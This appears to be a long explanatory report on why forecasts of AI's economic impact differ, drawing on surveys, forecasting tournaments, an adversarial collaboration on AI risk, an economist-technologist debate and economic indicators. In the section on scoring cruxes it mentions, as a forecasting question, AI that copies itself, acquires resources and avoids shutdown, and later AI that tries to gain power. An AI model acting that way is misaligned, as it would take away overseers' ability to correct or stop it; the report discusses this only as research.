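| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39 percent | 91 percent |
| Average share of their own working time that they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28 percent (people with jobs) | 75 percent |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030 | 5 percent (people with jobs) | over half |
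| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26 percent (people who use AI at work) | 59 percent |
| Growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4 percent | 17.1 percent |

The two groups have similar views of what AI can do now but disagree about its future. Answers to the question about Nobel-level discoveries are the clearest evidence for Cunningham's diagnosis, because the question concerns only AI's abilities and means the same thing to people in any profession.

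The questions about people's own work are harder to interpret. A plumber who expects AI to do 5 percent of their job and a programmer who expects it to do 80 percent could agree completely about the future of AI. Anthropic's staff probably do far more programming and other computer work than the average American worker. Some of the gap between 28 and 75 percent must therefore come from differences between their jobs, which both groups would accept.

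Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this link is very similar among the public and the staff. They concluded that the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do but don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. This fits Cunningham's view that people agree on the economics but disagree about the AI. But the link concerns only unemployment, and people who agree about that could still disagree about whether AI will raise growth by one percentage point or ten.

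### Where the implied growth rates come from

The researchers who ran Anthropic's survey calculated a 2030 growth rate for each person by putting their answers into the model of Korinek and colleagues, so the rates are not respondents' own forecasts. They included the 3,259 adults and 1,093 staff who had answered the necessary questions. The public's median was 5.4 percent, the same as the result of the model's middle scenario, and the staff's was 17.1 percent, higher than the result of its extreme scenario.

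People give much lower figures when they forecast growth themselves. In the Karger survey, the median forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4 percent among the public and 2.5 percent among employees of AI companies. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Karger respondents were different people, answered up to ten months earlier, and forecast a five-year average. Anthropic's staff may also expect more from AI than employees elsewhere in the industry. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2.5 and 17.1 percent, and much of it probably comes from the model's own assumptions.

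The model applies the same economic theory to everyone's answers. If an economist and an Anthropic employee gave identical answers about AI, adoption and jobs, it would calculate the same growth rate for both, even if the economist thought that weak links would hold output back much more than the model allows. The implied growth rates therefore can't show whether people agree on the theory itself.

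*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* finds that beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap between the two groups within the model. A small difference in the time a task takes can mean a large difference in output. If a task takes half as long with AI, a worker can do twice as many in an hour, and if it takes a quarter as long, four times as many, a 300 percent rise in productivity. Even the model's extreme scenario assumes an average rise of 123 percent on the work that people do with AI.

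Time savings are partly a question about AI and partly one about the economy, because they depend on how good the AI is but also on the task, the user's skill and how long it takes to check the result. Cunningham treats AI's effect on its users' productivity as a separate step from its capabilities. In the Karger survey, two people who assumed the same scenario but expected different time savings would be disagreeing about AI's effects. So time savings, the largest contributor to the gap in Anthropic's survey, are at least partly something Karger and colleagues would classify as economic.

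The survey is also limited as evidence about the dispute between economists and AI researchers because it compares staff with the general public and has no result for economists. Anthropic ran the staff poll itself, and the respondents chose to work at a company that benefits if AI transforms the economy. But they also use AI heavily and may know better than most people how much time it saves them. Anthropic states that their answers are not the company's plans or its official forecast.

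The groups also had slightly different answer options. The public could choose "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. The staff could only skip a question. The public sample consists of people who had signed up for online surveys, and the researchers weighted it to match the US adult population. The public's results were fairly stable when Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults in September. The implied growth rate was 5.6 percent, and the share who expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 percent.

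A single growth rate does not capture ordinary Americans' mixed expectations. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported that nearly 11,000 members of the public in a companion survey expected real productivity gains, along with some hardship for workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

### How far the answers fit together

Much of the conflict between these studies arises because they explain disagreements among different groups of people. Cunningham compared published forecasts, several of which describe different AI. Karger and colleagues asked people to assume the same AI and found that their forecasts still differed. Anthropic's staff and the American public expect different AI by 2030, but the survey contains little evidence about whether they also disagree about how an economy grows.

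The Karger survey is the strongest of the three tests for economists, because respondents could disagree about AI, the economy or both. Its result for this decade is hard to explain if economists simply doubt that AI will improve. No comparable test exists for the most optimistic insiders.

A growth forecast multiplies the chance of rapid AI by its effect, which also limits how precisely anyone can separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. The table shows overall growth forecasts for people who expect 2.5 percent growth without rapid AI.

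| Chance of rapid AI | Rapid AI adds 1 point | Rapid AI adds 12.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.7 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 100 percent | 3.5 percent | 15.0 percent |

Suppose one person forecasts 2.6 percent, in the top left of the table, and another forecasts 5.0 percent, in the middle of the right-hand column, a gap of 2.4 points. If the cautious person first adopts the other's probability, the forecast rises by only 0.1 points, and the remaining 2.3 seem to come from economics. If the cautious person first adopts the other's view of AI's effects, the forecast rises by 0.8 points, and the change in probability then adds 1.7. Beliefs about AI progress therefore account for about 5 percent of the gap or about 70 percent, depending only on which belief changes first.

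An economist in the top left of the table would have to change their mind about both AI and its effects to predict double-digit growth. Their forecast would rise to only 3.5 percent if they just became certain that rapid AI is coming, and to 3.3 percent if they just accepted that rapid AI would add 12.5 points to growth.

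## Does structured argument bring the two sides together?

The surveys and polls collected forecasts without making anyone defend them to an opponent. If economists and AI researchers disagree because they haven't understood each other's arguments, a long, well-organised debate should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea on people with opposing views of AI, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive study in 2023. Participants argued for two to four months, but their forecasts hardly converged.

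### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. In an account written with the institute, Rose Hadshar counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. The organisers set 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100.

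Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined a team of only superforecasters or only experts, then a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. Every team also wrote a summary of its members' reasoning. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

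Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) therefore proposed also rewarding people for insightful explanations and for predicting what other forecasters would say. The tournament offered both kinds of reward. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy explains that to predict the other group's answers, a participant would have to understand its most persuasive arguments.

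### The forecasts of explosive growth

For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that, in any year before 2100, world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent. According to Clancy, the median superforecaster first gave this a 5 percent chance and the median AI expert 25 percent. After the debate, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' was still 25 percent, so the ratio between the two had doubled from five to ten.

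The 25 percent figure comes from very few people. After the tournament, the institute repeated the question in a survey, and more participants answered it. Hadshar compares the tournament and survey medians, using tournament answers only from people who also took the survey.

| | Tournament | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75 percent (34 people) | 3 percent (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9 percent (10 people) | 10 percent (58 people) |
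| AI specialists | 25 percent (5 people) | 5 percent (23 people) |

In the larger sample, the AI specialists' median is close to the superforecasters'. The survey offered no rewards for good answers, so some people may have answered carelessly, but 23 specialists are a better sample than five. Much of the tenfold gap could be due to which specialists happened to answer the question during the tournament.

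The AI specialists' survey answers are inconsistent. The survey also asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined by the same growth threshold, and the 23 specialists gave a median of 15 percent. That is higher than their median for 2100, although an event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100. They apparently gave a higher probability when asked about transformative AI than when asked only about output, so neither median is a precise measure of what they believed.

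The tournament provides some evidence about the source of the disagreement. Participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 75 percent chance and five AI specialists gave it 87 percent. Someone who gives general AI a 75 percent chance and growth above 15 percent a 2.75 percent chance must think general AI has less than a 4 percent chance of bringing such growth. Based on the AI specialists' forecasts, that chance could be up to 29 percent. The superforecasters expected general AI to arrive later, leaving it less time to affect growth before 2100, but most of them thought it would come this century and still gave very fast growth almost no chance. As in the survey by Karger and colleagues, people disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects.

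### How the short-range questions turned out

The outcomes of 38 questions were known by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
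| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters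 in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. People with accurate short-range forecasts were as worried about long-range risks as the others. These results are a good reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did in 2022, but they help little in deciding which group to trust about 2100. None of the resolved questions concerned economic growth.

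### The adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worrying about AI, because they had dozens of other questions to answer. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study.

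The participants were 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and 11 people concerned about AI, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

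The sceptics read material on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
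| Median chance at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001 to 2 percent | 2.4 to 55 percent |

The debate probably caused even less convergence than the table suggests. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of the other side's case largely matched what that side wrote. For example, the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants saw no reliable way to make AI pursue the goals people want.

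The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of the kinds of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this long-run worry among sceptics. Economists who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy similarly expect its effects on growth to come later.

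### How the researchers scored cruxes

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. Four of the best became more precise questions that took about an hour.

For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and their forecast of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated what the forecast would have to be if the answer was no:

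forecast if no = (forecast today − chance of yes × forecast if yes) / (1 − chance of yes)

Suppose a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. They think a particular question has a 20 percent chance of being answered yes, and a yes would lower their forecast to 6.2 percent. A no must then raise it to 29.7 percent, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their likelihood, have to average 25 percent.

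The researchers scored each question in two ways. The "value of information" measures how much the answer would be expected to change one person's forecast, compared with learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as that certainty. The "value of discrimination" measures how much the answer would be expected to change the gap between two people. An informative question can score zero on this second measure, as with this imaginary pair:

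| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 25 percent | 1 percent | 24 points |
| If the answer is yes (20 percent chance) | 45 percent | 4 percent | 41 points |
| If the answer is no (80 percent chance) | 20 percent | 0.25 percent | 19.75 points |

The average gap afterwards is 0.2 × 41 + 0.8 × 19.75, or 24 points, the same as before. The average gap always stays the same when two people agree on how likely a yes is, unless the answer could reverse which of them has the higher forecast. A good crux is therefore usually a question whose answer they disagree about. If the concerned person gave a yes a 40 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 10 percent, with the same forecasts after a yes, and the true chance were midway between them at 25 percent, the average gap would fall to 18.5 points.

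One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would be less worried if several more years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

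People who think an event is very unlikely can't consistently expect to raise their forecast by much. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of raising that forecast to 1 percent. Likewise, a superforecaster who gives explosive growth a 2.5 percent chance can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of coming to agree with an AI expert who gives it 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if people could expect a single question to resolve most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The researchers did not ask how people would react to several surprising answers together, though such a combination might change their views much more.

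The concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or from AI that tried to gain power. Neither group would learn much about the risk of extinction from AI's near-term economic effects. Economic data could still help resolve the dispute over growth, because someone could see output double without becoming more worried about extinction.

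### An economist and a technologist

The sceptics in both exercises were mainly superforecasters rather than economists, and the search for cruxes was about catastrophe. Nobody appears to have published a similar exercise in which economists and AI researchers look for cruxes about growth and score them.

A 2023 written debate, *The Great Inflection?*, comes closest. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at MIT and Epoch AI, both assumed AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, including running companies and designing experiments. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average yearly rate, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance if such AI arrived. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent, and thought growth would most likely only just meet the definition if it did happen. Since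 both assumed the same AI, they were disagreeing about its effect on the economy.

Clancy mainly argued that automation has been going on for a long time without speeding up growth. He described a simple model in which people must complete many tasks to invent anything, and each task takes 1 percent more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the people they free can supply the extra hours, and growth stays at 2 percent. If machines took over half the tasks at once and everybody moved to the other half, invention would go only twice as fast. For growth to explode, automation has to become much faster or cover every task.

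Besiroglu agreed with this last point but expected AI to meet the condition. Earlier machines had each replaced a small part of production, and firms had to make many expensive changes to use them. AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, and companies could make it more capable by buying more computing power. He thought Clancy's argument required AI to be permanently unable to do about a quarter of all tasks.

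Even then, Besiroglu argued, digital workers would be very valuable. He conservatively estimated that if AI did 75 percent of tasks, having ten times as many digital workers would raise output as much as doubling every human input. Under the standard formula for combining tasks, three times as many would be enough if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, no number would be enough, because output would level off at about 1.8 times its original level unless displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. His claim therefore depends on how easily one task can substitute for another and on whether displaced workers can do the remaining tasks.

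Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, and drugs need clinical trials. Many jobs have left no data for a machine to learn from, audiences still pay to see people perform, and some work, such as advertising for rival products, mostly cancels itself out. Besiroglu had answers to several of these. A company that now launches one rocket and, after it explodes, spends a year on the next design could launch many designs at once. Simulations could replace some experiments, and the enormous profits would put pressure on governments to relax their rules. Clancy replied that each answer was speculative and that his case rested on all the bottlenecks together.

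By the end, Clancy had conceded that growth had sped up greatly before and that advanced AI would probably raise it again. Besiroglu had conceded that regulation might hold growth back, and considered any probability from 25 to 75 percent reasonable. But Clancy still would not trust economic models far outside the conditions they were built for, however many predicted explosive growth. Besiroglu would not accept that AI able to do nearly everything else would remain unable to do a convenient set of tasks. Clancy ended by proposing that they meet again once GDP per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

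### Why so few people changed their minds

Most of the evidence suggests that lack of time doesn't explain why the two sides still disagree. The sceptics in the second study spent a median of 80 hours on one subject, and their estimates moved by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group spent less than half as long, so more time might have affected them more. But Clancy has been discussing explosive growth for years, and in 2026 he wrote that people were still having the same debate with the same arguments.

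The rewards may have given participants little reason to change their minds. Participants could win a prize for predicting that the other group would answer 25 percent, even if they found that figure implausible. In the second study, the researchers paid people by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. Neither arrangement penalized participants for being wrong about 2100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the tournament, suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence confirming their views when the outcome was so far off that it was unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Overestimating other people's worry does suggest bias. The pattern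 of forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress would make the same forecasts.

Participants may also have been influenced by their peers. In the second study, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mainly treat such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something important, though some might simply follow the group.

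Clancy's own explanation is that the arguments are weak, and he suspects that people's views come mostly from the beliefs they started with. He admits this is partly circular, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition, but he also points to the arguments themselves. For example, a reader who doubts the assumptions behind Jones and Tonetti's simulations has little reason to accept either the explosive result or the ordinary one. Few theoretical arguments are strong enough to move a careful person from 2.5 to 25 percent, because that would take an argument or piece of evidence 13 times as likely to turn up if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

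Of these explanations, weak arguments best fit the second study's results. Participants understood their opponents' reasoning, and the sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them, though theory had not. When concerned participants lowered their forecasts, the reason they gave most often was the reaction to GPT-4, which was a real-world development rather than an argument.

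## Which disagreements could future evidence settle?

Governments already measure several of the quantities at issue in the dispute over growth, so new data could narrow it. The table shows what each side should expect to see. The dates are rough judgments of when a trend would be clear.

| Measure | If growth stays modest | If growth becomes explosive | Informative by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI by firms | most firms use it for a few tasks | firms hand over a large share of their work | 2028 |
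| Labour productivity | grows by 1.5 to 3 percent a year | growth passes 5 percent and keeps climbing | about 2030 |
| Jobs in exposed occupations | slow decline, mostly in junior jobs | fast decline that spreads to senior jobs | 2028 |
| Prices and spending in sectors AI has not automated | both keep rising relative to the rest of the economy | both rise at first, then fall as machines take over | the 2030s |
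| Investment in AI | levels off or collapses | keeps rising to a much larger share of output | 2028 |

### Use of AI by firms

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) reports that 25 percent said yes in the survey that ended on November 1, 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. The figure was 3.7 percent in September 2023, but the Bureau has changed its question twice since then. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then asked about any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10 to 18 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The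 second change has made little difference so far.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Eric Brown's *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (2026) summarises a Federal Reserve (2026) note that compared three measures from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, about 18 percent of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 78 percent of workers were at firms that used AI. The Census survey counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a large bank, whereas the Atlanta Fed counts all of a firm's workers if the firm uses AI anywhere. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for AI in September 2026. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and its records miss free tools.

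One low forecast, by Penn Wharton researchers, assumed that 40 to 50 percent of workers would use AI by the end of the forecast's first decade, but the worker survey found that 41 percent already did in 2025. If both define use in the same way, AI is spreading years faster than the researchers assumed.

But most firms still use AI lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the Census survey, found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 64 percent of adopters in the same survey changed nothing about the business to use it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

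The share of all work done with AI would distinguish between the forecasts much better than the share of firms that use it. Korinek and colleagues start from 1.4 percent in mid-2026, and their three scenarios reach 4, 12 and 30 percent by the start of 2030. If the share grows at a constant percentage rate in each scenario, it should be about 2.6, 4.8 or 8.1 percent by mid-2028. A share near 3 percent at that point would nearly rule out reaching 30 percent by the start of 2030, though growth could still speed up later.

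Firms have predicted their own adoption well. Around the turn of the year, 22 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and in July just under 22 percent were. So their stated plans are a useful early sign of whether adoption is speeding up.

### Productivity

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures may be revised upward, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised the estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about twice as fast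 between 1995 and 2004, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026).

Quarterly productivity figures are too erratic to settle much by themselves. If each typically differs from the underlying trend by 2.5 percentage points, the average of four quarters differs by about 1.25 points and the average of twenty by about 0.6. Five years of data could probably detect the 1.5-point rise in annual growth that Goldman Sachs expects. Detecting Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take more than 300 years, so productivity data could disprove his estimate but never confirm it. Growth of 10 percent would be obvious within a year or two.

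Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have begun. Fortune (2026) reported that he estimated productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025 and wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He relies on the productivity J-curve. A firm that pays its staff to redesign their work around AI records the extra hours but sells nothing more at first, so measured productivity falls. Later the new methods raise output without many more hours, and measured productivity rises quickly. Syverson expects the same pattern and told the Clark Center that official figures would probably overstate the gains later.

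One part of Brynjolfsson's evidence has since weakened. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he cited GDP growth of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when job growth was weak. That quarter's growth is now 0.2 percent in the official data charted in Courtenay Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Brynjolfsson said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. He co-founded an AI consulting firm, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

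Brynjolfsson has a public bet on productivity growth with the economist Robert Gordon, who has long argued that recent inventions matter less than earlier ones. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The period begins just before the pandemic, when productivity appeared to jump and then fall back. Syverson attributes these swings mostly to measurement problems. They should hardly affect the result, because the fall cancelled the rise.

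Brynjolfsson seems slightly ahead in the bet, and would need productivity growth of about 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year from now on to win. Productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). If it grew at the old rate of 1.5 percent until the end of 2023, the average so far is about 1.9 percent, using Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 and the latest annual figure for 2026. If growth in 2025 was instead 2 percent, the average is just above 1.8 percent. A win for Brynjolfsson would count against the most pessimistic forecasts, but 2 percent productivity growth fits Goldman Sachs's delayed boom, Moll and Imas's slow start and an explosion in the 2030s equally well.

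The answer also matters for the federal budget. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its economic forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent productivity increase proves temporary.

### Jobs in exposed occupations

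The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns young workers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company, which cover millions of workers. They compared people of the same age in occupations with different exposure to AI, and controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once. Since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no similar fall.

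Two other studies from that year found little effect. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings used the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. The mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who had not, and found no measurable effect on pay or hours.

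These results may conflict less than they seem to. A household survey includes too few young programmers or customer-service workers to track them closely. The Danish study follows people who already have jobs, so it can't easily detect jobs that firms never filled. The payroll study can detect a drop in hiring but can't easily show that AI caused it, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Controlling for firm-wide shocks removes some of this effect, but a firm that is cutting costs may stop hiring junior programmers first.

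By 2028 there should be enough data to tell these causes apart. If AI is responsible, the gap should widen as AI improves and spread to older workers. If high interest rates or earlier overhiring caused the gap, it should close as those effects fade.

Firms report that AI has had almost no effect on their total employment. In the Census survey's latest questions on this, from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not affected how many people they employed, 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. According to Tabarrok, the answers were similar two years earlier. These results are consistent with the payroll study, because if young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2 percent of all employees, a 13 percent fall in their number reduces total employment by only about a quarter of a percent.

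There are early signs that AI is automating more work. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years and raise productivity by 1.4 percent, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That productivity forecast is well above Acemoglu's but far below explosive growth. Nine in ten of the executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

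Job losses would reveal little about growth in any case, since "so-so automation" could raise unemployment while growth stayed at 2 percent.

### Prices and spending outside the automated sectors

If weak links limit growth, the work AI can't do should become relatively expensive and take up more of people's spending. Health care is the most important case in the United States, where it accounts for roughly 18 percent of GDP. Official statistics already track the price of a hospital stay and the share of income people spend on health, education and housing.

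The prices of hospital care and university tuition rose faster than other prices for decades before generative AI, and an ageing population spends more on health whatever happens to technology. Only a clear change in those trends would provide new evidence. Even a faster rise would not at first show which side was right, since an economy on its way to full automation also has bottlenecks. Forecasts of explosive growth would gain more support if the relative price of care fell while patients received more of it, because that would suggest machines were taking over one of the hardest sectors to automate.

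Overall inflation measures the general rise in prices, so it cannot show which sectors have become relatively scarce. Consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, or 3.3 percent without food and energy, according to Courtenay Brown. War with Iran had raised energy costs.

Housing may offer an early example of a bottleneck. Investment in homes fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after house building had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the third-quarter fall to data centres crowding out home building. This would happen if both needed the same electricians and materials. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates. Data on construction wages and material costs would help to show which explanation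 is right.

### Investment

AI investment is growing quickly. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment rose at annual rates of 12.7 percent overall, 37.4 percent for information-processing equipment and 9.6 percent for software. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) puts investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026.

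Total AI spending could exceed $1 trillion, or between 3 and 4 percent of US output. Erdil and Besiroglu's path to explosive growth requires a country to invest 20 to 30 percent of its output across all kinds of capital. If AI spending levels off at a few percent of output, fast growth from adding ever more digital workers becomes much less plausible for the next decade.

A continued rise in AI spending would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because it reflects what investors hope to earn, and they have been wrong before. In the 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far too much cable. Suppliers also finance some of their customers. Bloom's example is Nvidia's agreement to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips. The macroeconomists in the survey Econbrowser describes thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause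 of the next recession, but most often expected that recession in 2029 or later.

### Shenk's three tests

In his essay for AI Frontiers, published in May 2026, Anton Shenk traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions and proposes a way to test each:

- **Whether AI can learn hard tasks.** If copywriters' wages fall while nurses, teachers and tradespeople stay valuable, Acemoglu is right that AI masters only tasks with a clear measure of success. If wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is working its way up to the harder tasks.
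- **Whether institutions block adoption.** If use of AI speeds up in heavily regulated sectors such as health care, rules and liability are weaker obstacles than the OECD's forecast implies. If it stalls there, they are binding.
- **Whether AI can automate innovation.** If patents per dollar of research rise, clinical trials succeed more often and research output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers, AI is speeding up discovery.

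Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", partly on the grounds that AI use was below 10 percent in most sectors. That figure does not fit the current data. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use that same month at 19.8 percent across all firms, and at about 14 percent even in retail.

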